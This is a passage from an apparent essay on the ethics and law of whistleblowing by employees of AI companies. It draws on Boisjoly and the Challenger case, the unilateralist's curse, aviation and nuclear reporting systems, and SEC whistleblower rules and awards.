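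Boisjoly did not go to the press that night. De George's rule did not clearly permit him to, because he had told his superiors but not the board. This looks like a fault in the rule, since nobody could have convened a board before morning. Bok's exception for urgent cases would have covered him. It is harder to argue that he had a duty to go public. His data had not persuaded Thiokol's managers, and he had no strong evidence that a late call to a newspaper would stop the launch. He also had a family and, at his age, little prospect of another job (Texas A&M University teaching case, 2017).

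But in the preceding six months, Boisjoly had a written warning and enough time to go to the board, and then to the public if the board did nothing. Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7* concludes that he could do nothing effective without violating what he saw as his obligations to his employer. If De George is right, those obligations were weaker than Boisjoly believed.

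Davis tests his own theory on Boisjoly's testimony to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. The crew was already dead, so the testimony could not prevent the harm Boisjoly had warned about. But he had worked on the boosters and taken part in the argument over the launch. If he had let an incomplete account stand, he would have helped his company mislead the commission.

A defender of De George has two replies. De George's rule gives conditions under which an engineer may go public but does not rule out others, so testimony that falls outside it need not be wrong. The testimony could also help prevent another accident, because the remaining shuttles relied on boosters of the same design. One could also count a false historical record as a harm, but then "harm" would mean little more than "wrong". These replies show that De George can allow the testimony. They do not explain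 why Boisjoly seems to have owed it regardless of its consequences, which Davis explains better.

Boisjoly's example is a limited guide to leaking because he was answering an official inquiry. His testimony resembles an employee's frank answers to a regulator more than a decision to send files to a journalist. Even so, Santa Clara University reports that Thiokol treated him as a traitor and eventually put him on permanent leave for speaking publicly about its part in the disaster. The American Association for the Advancement of Science later gave him a prize for scientific freedom and responsibility.

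### Evidence, motive and the public interest

Kumar and Santoro's own account, published in 2017, fills the gap that De George left about evidence. They consider a disclosure justified if it meets certain standards of communication, is made with the right kind of intent, and addresses a matter of public interest. They are political philosophers writing about classified government information, so applying their account to companies extends it beyond its original subject.

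The standards of communication require the whistleblower to be as informative as possible for her audience, to disclose nothing she knows to be false, and to have adequate evidence for what she discloses. None of these standards directly limits the disclosure of true, well-evidenced material that is dangerous in itself, so an AI employee would need another rule for such material.

Kumar and Santoro propose a "harm test" for intent. Roughly, the whistleblower passes if she expects to lose more from the disclosure than she expects to gain. People with mixed motives can pass, such as an employee who resents her manager but risks her career to reveal a real danger. But the test measures the employee's sacrifice, so a reckless person who sacrifices a great deal could also pass. Effective laws against retaliation would also make the test harder to pass. An employee with complete protection would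 have little to lose, so a modest advantage, such as a job offer from a competitor, could make her fail. Kumar and Santoro accept that the test is not sufficient on its own.

Motive probably does little to distinguish good disclosures from bad ones. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 87% of the whistleblowers it examined appeared to have acted at least partly for moral reasons, though it calls the result surprising and invites scepticism. Someone who sincerely wants to protect the public can still misread a test, and a memo disclosed out of revenge may be genuine.

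Rahul Sagar, a political theorist, doubts that officials should disclose secrets on their own judgement. He argues that nobody elected them to do so, and that they should at least identify themselves so the public can examine their motives. Kumar and Santoro reply that an anonymous disclosure with proper evidence is better than silence when the public interest is at stake and the law offers no protection. A regulator who receives an anonymous tip about a missing test can ask the company for the results without knowing who sent the tip.

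Sagar's other main objection is that an insider rarely has all the relevant information. She may not know why her superiors kept something secret or what will follow if she reveals it. Kumar and Santoro think this objection demands too much, because every choice under uncertainty has the same defect. They suggest that evidence of a crime or a gross violation of rights can be reason enough to act despite incomplete information, but an employee at an AI company will often have no such evidence.

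### Where AI strains the theories

Boisjoly also could not be certain of harm, since earlier shuttles had flown with the same kind of joint and returned. But he could point to a particular part that might fail on a particular morning. A test that shows a dangerous capability usually leaves much more uncertain, including whether users could elicit it after release and whether anyone would use it to hurt people. If De George's condition required near-certainty, it would forbid most warnings about catastrophic AI risk until they were too late to help.

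A small chance of a very large harm can be serious enough to justify breaking confidentiality. But many safety researchers already believe that advanced AI as a whole carries such a chance, and if that belief were sufficient, they could justify publishing almost anything their employers hold. The evidence therefore has to support a more specific claim, such as that a particular model did a particular thing in a particular test. General pessimism about AI is an opinion, which an employee can publish without disclosing any confidential documents.

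Partial information is a more practical problem. The employee who finds a test missing from a safety report may not know that the testers later discovered a fault in the test, or that the company retrained the model and privately told a regulator. Asking her manager might settle the matter in a day. This is a good reason to try internal channels first, even for someone who owes the company no loyalty. This reason no longer applies if asking would let the company destroy the evidence, or if nobody will reply before the release.

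If the company has broken no law, the employee also lacks a public standard for calling its conduct wrong. Kumar and Santoro point out that governments can abuse power without breaking the law, and the same seems true of companies. But an employee who relies only on her own view of acceptable risk is asking the public to prefer it to her employer's. She has a stronger case if the company has contradicted its own statements. If it said that a published report covered its important safety tests, she can show that it left one out without first having to convince people that AI is dangerous. If the company published that test's result and released the model anyway, she may strongly disagree with the decision, but she has no hidden fact to expose.

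De George's demand for documents creates a different problem. A report on a faulty fuel tank helps prove the danger without giving anyone a new way to cause it, but the prompts in a test log might help prove a danger and also show people how to cause it. A description of a training method could also help a rival build a model with the same dangerous capability, which would harm the public as well as the company. So the evidence that would best convince an impartial expert may be evidence the employee should show to no one else.

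### The unilateralist's curse

Each of these judgements could be wrong, and at a large company many people may be making them about the same file. Suppose publishing the file would do more harm than good, and 100 insiders decide independently whether to disclose it, each with a 1% chance of wrongly doing so. The chance that at least one discloses it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If each insider has a 5% chance of error, it is over 99%.

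| Insiders who can disclose | Chance of at least one wrong disclosure if each errs 1% of the time | If each errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% |

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a problem they call the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any member of a group can take a step on her own that affects everyone. Even if all of them are careful and mean well, the one who most overrates the benefits will act, and the others can't reverse what she has done. They propose that each person give weight to the group's judgement. An employee who knows that dozens of thoughtful colleagues have seen the same file and said nothing should ask whether they have noticed something she has missed.

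The calculation assumes that the insiders judge independently, but colleagues rarely do, because they read the same documents, attend the same meetings and talk to each other. If all 100 always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a wrong disclosure would be 1%, as it is for one person. The real figure is probably between 1% and 63%. But shared information also makes agreement less reassuring, because everyone may have relied on the same misleading memo.

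Staying silent can also be a mistake, and when it is, the public is better off if more people are in a position to disclose. If 100 people each have a 5% chance of making a justified disclosure, someone almost certainly will. If only three people know, the chance is 14%. The curse is therefore weakest in a case like the omitted test, where perhaps a handful of people understand what is missing. The greater risk there may be that nobody says anything.

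Colleagues may be silent because they are afraid. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* identified fear of retaliation as a deterrent in 13 of its 30 cases and social pressures in 14, though many other cases were unclear. The study covers only people who eventually spoke up, so it doesn't show how many others stayed quiet out of fear. An employee who takes her colleagues' silence as opposition to disclosure may be including some who agree with her but can't afford to lose their jobs. Weak laws against retaliation make that silence even harder to interpret.

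Consulting a colleague can reduce an employee's risk of error without requiring her to defer to a silent majority. Suppose each of the 100 insiders will disclose only if one colleague independently agrees, and everyone has a 5% chance of error. The chance that both people are wrong is 0.25%, so the chance of at least one wrong disclosure falls from over 99% to about 22%. With a 1% chance of error, it falls from 63% to about 1%. These figures are optimistic, because the colleague will hear the employee's side first and may share her mistakes. They don't apply if she keeps asking colleagues until one agrees. A sceptic from another team would be a better choice than a friend who already shares her fears, if he is cleared to see the material.

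Reporting to a confidential recipient addresses the problem more fundamentally than redaction, because the recipient can check a report before the material becomes public. If 20 employees send mistaken reports to a regulator, the regulator can compare them, ask the company for its explanation and close the file. If one of the 20 posts the material online, nobody can check it first. A bad or captured regulator may also close a file that deserves attention, so an employee may sometimes need another recourse. Redaction limits the damage if she is wrong, but doesn't make her less likely to be wrong.

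### The memo, the logs and the design description

An employee can draw a fairly practical set of questions from these theories. The European Court of Human Rights considers several of the same questions when deciding whether the law should protect a public disclosure.

1. What specific danger or deception does the information reveal, and how bad could the consequences be?
2. Is the evidence good enough to convince an impartial person who has heard the company's explanation?
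3. Has she tried the people who could correct the problem, or does she have a good reason not to?
4. Does this recipient need this document in order to act?
5. What damage could the document do if she is wrong, or if it spreads further than she intended?

In the omitted-test example, if the company presented its report as complete, the deception is fairly clear, but the harm is uncertain. The employee should first ask why the test is missing, unless asking would plainly be useless or there is no time. She needs little justification to raise the matter with her manager or the board.

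If their answers do not explain the omission, she would be justified in giving the memo to a regulator. It contains no trade secret, and the company's interest in avoiding embarrassment is weak compared with the public's interest in an accurate safety report. METR or another independent evaluator could also be suitable if it can keep the memo confidential and has the expertise to judge it, especially where no regulator has that expertise.

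The employee should go to a journalist only after the company and any competent authority have failed to respond adequately, or when a release is so close that they cannot respond in time. Even then, she should hold back the memo unless the company denies what she says. If she has to show it, she should conceal the names of junior colleagues who had no say in the decision. Concealing them does not weaken the story, and Bok's concern for fairness to the accused is a reason to do it.

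Whether she *must* go this far depends on her role. If she ran the test or helped to write the report, Davis gives her a strong reason to correct the deception even if she doubts that anyone will listen. If she only came across the memo, she should still raise it internally, but De George would not require her to risk her career on a disclosure with little chance of success. Kumar and Santoro would consider disclosure a duty if she were the only person who knew.

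She should be more careful with the logs. She can tell a regulator or a trusted evaluator that the logs exist and give the date of the test, its purpose and an outline of the result. If the recipient needs the logs to check her account, she can supply an extract without the prompts that drew out the capability. She should hand over the full logs only if the recipient needs them and can store them securely. She should not give a journalist the dangerous parts, even after every other process has failed, because publishing them could cause the kind of harm she wants to prevent.

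The description of the model's design doesn't help show whether the company left a test out of its report, so she has no good reason to disclose it to anyone outside the company. She would have one if the test had shown that the design caused the danger and nobody could explain the problem without describing the design. She could then be justified in giving the relevant part to a regulator with technical staff and secure storage, but not to a newspaper.

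## Aviation and nuclear power: protecting people who report hazards

Aviation and nuclear power already have regulators with technical staff, and both industries have spent decades working out how to get people to report hazards. They use two kinds of protection. A pilot who reports a mistake to a confidential system gets limited immunity from the regulator's penalties. A mechanic or reactor engineer whose employer punishes her for reporting a hazard can bring a retaliation claim.

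### The crash that led to a reporting system

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia when its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

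NASA's accounts differ on whether the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, also knew. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says the information stayed within United. But Connell (2017), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, writes that the FAA had it too. If she is right, telling the regulator was not enough, because it had no way to pass the warning on.

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and soon concluded that people would report more freely to an agency that could not punish them. It chose NASA, which does aviation research but does not enforce aviation rules. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, mostly with FAA money.

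### What happens to a report

Anyone can file a report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. They can describe their own mistake, someone else's, or a hazard that involves no violation. In one recent report, a private pilot took off just in time to clear a pickup truck on the runway. An airport employee had let the driver go there to look for a hubcap.

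FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's briefing describe roughly the following steps.

1. The reporter fills in a form online or on paper. A strip on the form holds her name and contact details.
2. NASA records the date of receipt, and two analysts read the report within five working days.
3. The analysts refer any report of a crime to the Justice Department and the FAA. They refer any report of an accident to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. In both cases the reporter's name stays on the report.
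4. If any other report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an alert to an organisation that may be able to correct it.
5. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then returns the strip to her as a receipt and keeps no copy.
6. Analysts remove whatever else could identify the people involved, put the most useful reports in a public database, and destroy the originals.

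NASA therefore knows the reporter's identity for a short time, so it can ask her questions. After that it no longer has her name and cannot reveal it, even under pressure. The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it. The FAA has a reason to reassure people, because it wants them to file reports, but a serious leak would probably have become known in fifty years. A colleague who was in the same cockpit may still recognise the event.

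### The FAA's limited immunity

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports that could identify anyone, and not to use any report, or information derived from one, to penalise people. Crimes and accidents are exceptions. The FAA can still act on evidence from other sources, such as radar data showing that a pilot flew below her assigned altitude.

A separate waiver helps her in that situation. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

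- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The violation did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that she lacked the qualifications or competence for her work.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that she filed. She usually has to decide whether to file before she knows if the FAA noticed her mistake, so it makes sense to file after any mistake that might be penalized. This gives people a selfish reason to share information that could save others.

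The waiver works much better for honest mistakes than for misconduct. A mechanic who knowingly skips an inspection because her manager told her to gets no waiver, because she broke the rule deliberately. The FAA's promises also do not bind her employer, so if the airline recognises her report and fires her, she has to rely on the law against retaliation.

### How much the system receives, and what comes of it

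NASA's reporting system received 9,881 reports in April 2026, according to the agency's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026). About half came from airline and air-taxi pilots, and only 281 came from mechanics. The system received about 400 reports a month in its first years and has now received over 2.3 million. NASA says it generally gets more than 10,000 a month, but it counted 8,846 in February 2026.

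These totals do not directly measure how dangerous flying is or how much people trust the system. The yearly total fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, almost certainly because the pandemic grounded many flights.

NASA issued 52 alerts in April 2026, about one for every 190 reports. It cannot order anyone to fix a hazard. Connell counts 2,100 alerts from 2007 to 2016 and 887 responses. In 21% of the responses, the recipient said it had acted because of the alert, and in another 12% it said it had begun to. In a further 21%, the recipient disputed the facts, which is unsurprising because NASA does not verify the reports it receives. If each response concerned a different alert, recipients credited about one alert in seven with prompting action. Some recipients that never replied may also have acted.

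Many of the resulting corrections are small. In 2023, after an alert about confusing markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake the closed pavement for a taxiway. Such corrections are useful because the same confusion could eventually cause a collision.

Connell, who directed the system, says it is not for whistleblowing or enforcement. NASA removes the names of companies as well as people, so its database can show that a type of aircraft has a fault but not that a particular airline is hiding one. A similar system for AI could warn other developers that a model had shown a dangerous capability in a certain kind of test. It would do little for the employee in the omitted-test example, who wants her own company to correct its safety report. Immunity from a regulator would not help her much either, because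 she did not make the mistake she is reporting. Her greater risk is that her employer will fire or sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

### The right to claim after retaliation

Congress has passed separate laws protecting aviation, nuclear and railway workers from retaliation. The aviation statute, AIR21, covers airlines, aircraft manufacturers, and their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It protects an employee who tells her employer or the federal government about a violation or alleged violation of aviation safety law. It also protects her if her employer learns she is about to report and fires her first.

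OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry* adds that employees may refuse work they reasonably believe would make them break a safety rule, so the mechanic whose manager tells her to skip an inspection could refuse. If she obeys and reports it later, AIR21 can still protect her from retaliation by her employer, because it excludes only employees who deliberately cause a violation without direction from the company. AIR21 does not list journalists or independent experts among the people she can tell.

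The FAA investigates only the alleged safety violation, while OSHA investigates the retaliation complaint. The Labor Department must notify the FAA of each complaint and the evidence supporting it, so the FAA may learn of a hazard from an employee who filed only to get her job back.

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA) protects nuclear workers in a similar way. It covers companies that hold or are seeking a nuclear licence, their contractors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It protects an employee who tells her employer about an alleged violation of nuclear law, refuses to take part in it after pointing it out, or testifies before Congress.

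Under Section 211, the NRC also must not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because a retaliation claim is pending. If the Labor Department finds no retaliation, the NRC must ignore that finding when it decides whether the hazard exists. Keeping the two questions separate is sensible, because an engineer can lose her claim for reasons unrelated to the reactor. She may have filed too late, or the employer may have had another good reason to dismiss her.

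The *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)* covers more than either of the other statutes. Besides reports of violations, it protects "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition". A conductor who reports a dangerous stretch of track does not have to identify a rule the railway has broken. This may be the most useful idea in the three statutes for AI employees, and Grassley's federal AI bill would adopt a version of it.

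The rail statute also lists who can receive an employee's report of a violation: government agencies, members of Congress, and people in the company with authority over her or over the problem. It does not specify who can receive a report of a hazardous condition, but a conductor would be taking a risk if she assumed that she could therefore report one to a newspaper.

Employees cannot waive their rights under the rail statute through any agreement or condition of employment, including an exit agreement. The Transportation Department must not disclose the name of an employee who reports a violation unless she consents in writing or the case goes to the Attorney General for enforcement.

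| | Aviation (AIR21) | Nuclear (Section 211) | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety problems an employee can report | Actual or alleged violations | Alleged violations | Violations and hazardous conditions |
| Time to file a complaint | 90 days | 180 days | 180 days |
| If the Labor Department has not reached a final decision | No right to start again in court | Federal court after one year | Federal court after 210 days, with a jury if either side asks |
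| Punitive damages | None listed | None listed among the Labor Department's remedies | Up to $250,000 |

All three statutes use the contributing-factor test.

### When the process takes years

AIR21's greatest weakness is probably that an employee cannot take her claim to a trial court if the Labor Department is slow. After OSHA decides, either side can ask for a hearing before a department judge. The losing side can then appeal to a review board and eventually to a federal appeals court. A large company can afford to wait much longer than an employee who has lost her salary.

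Workers who have the option of going to court may still wait years for a result. Curtis Rookaird, the BNSF conductor, had that option under the rail statute and waited six years for a jury's verdict.

### Making it normal to raise concerns

Even a quick and successful retaliation claim compensates only the worker who brought it, and by then her colleagues have seen what happened to her. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) warns that retaliation has a "chilling effect" on other workers. Even if the company had a legitimate reason to dismiss her, colleagues who believe she was punished for speaking up may keep quiet when they find a cracked pipe.

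The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects the companies it licenses to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which staff feel free to raise concerns with management or the NRC without fear of retaliation. A company should review each concern promptly, prioritize it by its importance for safety, and tell the employee what it decided. The NRC accepts that some concerns will be minor or mistaken.

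The NRC also recognises that some employees will not want to raise concerns with their supervisor, even at a well-run plant, and suggests alternatives such as a more senior manager, an ombudsman or a dedicated programme for employee concerns. Supervisors may need training so that they do not treat someone who bypasses them as a "problem employee". The NRC thinks the success of these programmes depends mainly on visible support from management and on what employees think of them. Even a well-designed reporting line is of little use if staff believe that using it will cost them any chance of promotion.

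The NRC had to decide whether employees should go to their employer first. In its 1995 draft, it wrote that employees who reported to the NRC still had a duty to inform their employer, except in limited situations. Critics objected that this would discourage people who feared retaliation from contacting the NRC. The NRC deleted the sentence but kept a softer expectation that employees would normally tell their employer before they contacted the NRC, or at the same time.

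The employee in the omitted-test example would benefit from telling her manager and the regulator at the same time. Her manager could explain why the test was missing, and the regulator would already know about it if the company tried to hide the problem. There is also less reason to make her wait for an internal process to fail before she goes to a regulator than before she goes to the public.

The policy only states what the NRC expects, and it does not require companies to set up alternative channels. But separate regulations forbid retaliation, and the NRC can take enforcement action against a company that breaks them. If a contractor retaliates, the NRC may act against both the contractor and the plant operator that hired it, so plant operators have a reason to check how their contractors treat their staff.

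An NRC penalty against an employer does not give the employee her job back. She has to file a separate complaint with the Labor Department for that. The NRC chooses which allegations to investigate partly by their importance, so an employee with a good but relatively minor case may have only her Labor Department complaint to rely on.

### What AI would need

An AI company could adopt the NRC's policy, but no US agency has power over frontier developers comparable to the NRC's power over nuclear operators. Nuclear operators need a licence and airlines need a certificate, so both have a strong reason to satisfy regulators that can judge technical complaints. NASA's analysts are pilots, controllers and mechanics who had more than 600 years of combined experience by 2023. An agency that received test logs from an AI company's employee would need similarly expert staff to tell a dangerous result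 from a badly designed test.

Aviation also has agreed categories of hazard. The FAA and NASA drew up a list of serious incidents that analysts always code in full, including near collisions in the air, loss of control, and flight towards terrain. Analysts can therefore compare different crews' reports of the same kind of event. AI developers have no equally settled list. One company might treat a successful attempt to get around a model's safeguards as a serious incident, while another logs it as an ordinary bug. The rail statute's protection for people who report hazardous conditions would also be harder to apply to AI, because a judge can understand a broken rail more easily than a disputed test score.

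Agreed categories would not give AI companies a reason to share what they know. United would have lost almost nothing by telling TWA about the mountain, and all airlines suffer if a crash frightens passengers away. But an AI developer that describes an incident may reveal how it trains its models, or give customers a reason to choose a competitor. Dangerous prompts also should not be put in a public database like NASA's.

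Removing names from reports would also protect AI employees less than it protects aviation workers. Connell estimated that in 2017 the US had about 1.1 million people who might report aviation hazards, spread across many employers. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual test might identify the company, and perhaps the tester, even with the names removed.

These problems may not rule out a confidential reporting system for AI. NASA runs a similar system for the railways and says that people in healthcare, firefighting and cybersecurity have built their own. Cybersecurity is the closest parallel, because companies there also compete and the details of a weakness can help an attacker. A reporting system for AI could begin with problems that several developers share, such as faults in common testing software, and send alerts only to those developers' security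 teams.

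## Finance: rules against silencing employees, and rewards for reporting

Unlike the aviation, nuclear and rail statutes, US securities law offers a share of the penalty to the person whose information led to it. It also lets the SEC punish a company for the wording of a confidentiality agreement, even if the company has not fired anyone. Most of these rules come from Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis.

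### The Sarbanes-Oxley claim

Sarbanes-Oxley mainly covers companies with publicly traded securities and their subsidiaries and contractors. According to the U.S. Code, an employee can report to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or someone at the company who supervises her or has authority to investigate, but the law does not list journalists or independent evaluators.

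The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct violates an SEC rule, a federal law on fraud against shareholders, or one of four criminal statutes on mail, wire, bank and securities fraud. Wire fraud is the use of electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deceit, and its victims need not be shareholders. So if a listed AI company lies about a model's safety to win a customer's contract, an employee who reports it may have a claim even if no investor was told the lie.

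She has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can start again in federal court before a jury, which an airline mechanic cannot do. If she wins, she gets her job back, her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including lawyers' fees. The company cannot use a contract to make her waive these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration.

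Trevor Murray's case shows how hard it can be to keep a court victory. Murray wrote research for UBS's clients on securities backed by commercial mortgages. He told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to slant his reports in their favour, and UBS fired him in 2012. A jury later awarded him $903,300, which the law firm Miller Nash breaks down into $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for non-economic harm. His lawyers' fees and costs came to another $1.77 million.

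In 2022 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the verdict because the jury had not been required to find retaliatory intent. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 2024. In February 2025 the Second Circuit threw out the verdict again, this time because the trial judge had told jurors that whistleblowing was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes Judge Michael Park as saying that it must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal. According to the Second Circuit, UBS argued that the jury could have found for Murray just because whistleblowing generally tends to get people fired.

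Murray told the Supreme Court in his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that eight other circuits use the definition the Second Circuit rejected. The Court declined to take the case that November (Claims Journal, *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award*, 2025). More than thirteen years after his dismissal, Murray still had no award, although the Supreme Court had earlier ruled for him on intent. An employee in New York now needs somewhat better evidence of causation than one in a circuit that accepts the broader definition.

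### Who has to hear it first

Dodd-Frank created another claim for retaliation, which lets employees go straight to federal court and recover double back pay. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, tried to use it after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations and lost his job. He had not told the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley claim. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

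| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Mainly companies with publicly traded securities, their subsidiaries and contractors | Any employer |
| Whom the employee must have told | A supervisor or internal investigator, a federal agency, or Congress | The SEC |
| First step | A complaint to the Labor Department within 180 days | A lawsuit in federal court |
| Lost pay | Back pay with interest | Double back pay with interest |

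The ruling matters a great deal at AI companies whose shares do not trade publicly. An employee of such a company who reports suspected securities fraud to her manager usually has neither claim until she also writes to the SEC. The philosophers' advice to try internal channels first could therefore leave her without legal protection, unless she writes to the SEC the same day.

### Rule 21F-17

Rule 21F-17, the basis of the 2024 complaint about OpenAI, forbids obstructing reports to the SEC. A company may not prevent a report by enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one, except for some information that lawyers hold about their clients. The SEC has treated an agreement's wording alone as a violation.

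The SEC brought its first case under its rule against silencing employees in 2015. KBR, an engineering contractor, had required witnesses in its internal investigations to sign a statement that they could be fired for discussing the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no one the statement had kept from coming forward, but KBR paid a $130,000 penalty and changed the wording.

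In 2023 the SEC fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million. The firm's employment agreements prohibited employees from disclosing confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for the SEC. The firm also withheld many departing employees' deferred pay until they stated that they had filed no complaint with a government agency, much as OpenAI used vested equity. That year the SEC also fined Monolith Resources, an energy technology company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made employees give up any whistleblower reward. Monolith was privately held, so private AI companies can't assume they are exempt from the rule.

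A $10 million penalty would matter little to a large AI developer, but a public finding that it had silenced its staff might matter more. The rule's effect also depends on the SEC's willingness to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results* notes that the year's results included no violations of the whistleblower rules.

Even a well-enforced rule against silencing employees does not cancel the rest of a confidentiality agreement. It also does not specify how many company files an employee may copy as evidence, which became the central dispute when an auditor took documents from the bank BofI.

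### How the rewards work

When Congress wrote Dodd-Frank, a Senate committee observed that whistleblowers often risk "career suicide". The Act therefore pays those who voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that the award is 10% to 30% of the money collected. The percentage applies to the whole sum, including the first $1 million.

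Suppose the SEC orders an AI company to pay $20 million for misleading investors, and collects $12 million. The whistleblower award must be between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. The SEC normally starts from the full 30% if it expects that to be at most $5 million, so a single whistleblower would probably receive $3.6 million. That starting point doesn't apply if she unreasonably delayed reporting, took part in the misconduct or interfered with her company's internal reporting system. She could also get less if she gave the SEC only limited help. If several people qualify, they share the award.

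A whistleblower receives no money unless the SEC collects some. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC approved an award for a whistleblower who had identified witnesses and helped its staff prepare subpoenas, but there was no money to pay out.

For larger awards, the SEC considers how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. It can also pay more to whistleblowers who used their company's internal reporting system. In April 2026 it awarded over $50 million for a tip that led to an investigation of misleading disclosures to investors, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026). Even at the maximum rate, an award of that size requires about $167 million in collected sanctions.

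Bullock and Arnold report that the programme had paid more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025. The yearly totals below come mostly from National Law Review's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* and follow the SEC's fiscal year, which ends in September.

| Fiscal year | Awards | People | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $600 million | 68 | 784 |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | 583 |
| 2025 | About $60 million | 48 | 456 |
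| 2026 | Over $158 million | 65 | 348 |

Smoak (2026), writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, sees strong support for the programme at the agency but a stingier approach to awards in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. The fall in enforcement may matter more than stingier awards in the long run, because cases take years to produce awards. The SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal year 2026. Even if it collected every dollar and whistleblowers had contributed to every case, it could pay them at most about $329 million from those orders.

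A few people receive most of the award money. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, counted $88 million in awards by early August 2026, nearly 90% of which had gone to three people. Fourteen others had each received less than $500,000. The median engineer at Anthropic earns more than that in a year, according to figures cited by Ganz and Koch, and an award may take years to arrive. An AI employee who expects to lose her career would be unwise to count on one to replace her income.

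The chance of any award is also small. According to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026), the SEC received about 26,000 tips in fiscal year 2026 and paid 65 people. A serious whistleblower's odds are better than 65 in 26,000, because awards are usually for tips from earlier years and many tips are poor. In fiscal year 2025, two people sent about 12,000 of the SEC's roughly 27,000 tips.

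### People who told their company or the press first

Two cases from 2026 show that a useful disclosure can bring no award. In one, an employee complained internally, her company passed the allegations to the government, and the SEC investigated and recovered a penalty. She wrote to the SEC only afterwards. SEC rules let an employee report internally first if she gives the SEC the same information within 120 days, which she had not done. The SEC refused her an award, and the D.C. Circuit (2026) considered her challenge.

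In the other, a man told journalists about misconduct at a large company. The SEC opened an investigation because of the news reports, and it later won its case. He answered questions from Congress and SEC staff, but did not file the SEC's form until more than eleven months after the staff first contacted him. The SEC denied him an award because the law requires a whistleblower to come forward "voluntarily", which the SEC interprets in its rules as coming forward before the authorities ask.

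In *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Rogers (2026) upheld that interpretation for the appeals court. She also held that the SEC had not properly explained why it refused to make an exception, and told it to reconsider. In August, Doe asked the Supreme Court for more time to seek review of the decision. A whistleblower who talks to journalists can still qualify for a reward if she also reports to the SEC, or to one of several other authorities, before they contact her.

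*Don't Forget to Tip the Tipster* (Schepis, 2025) argues that refusing to reward people who go to the media first defies the purpose of anti-corruption law. That seems right in Doe's case, because his disclosure started the investigation. But a general policy of rewarding only people who go to the SEC first has an advantage when the information is dangerous, because the regulator can examine it before anyone publishes it.

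### What the law covered when Frances Haugen spoke

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. Her lawyers filed complaints with the SEC arguing that Facebook had misled investors, because its public statements about matters such as Instagram's effect on teenagers contradicted its own research. She also gave documents to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories based on them that September. Congress received redacted copies, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee in October.

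Rule 21F-17 barred Facebook from using a confidentiality agreement to stop her from telling the SEC about possible securities violations, and Dodd-Frank protected her from retaliation for doing so. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports of fraud to Congress, so it could protect her for the evidence of fraud she gave there, but not for everything she said about children's safety.

Neither Act protected Haugen's disclosure to the newspaper, though the public learned most of what it knows about the documents from the press. She could safely send a document to the SEC, but she could still be sued for sending the same document to a reporter.

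### Whether the system works

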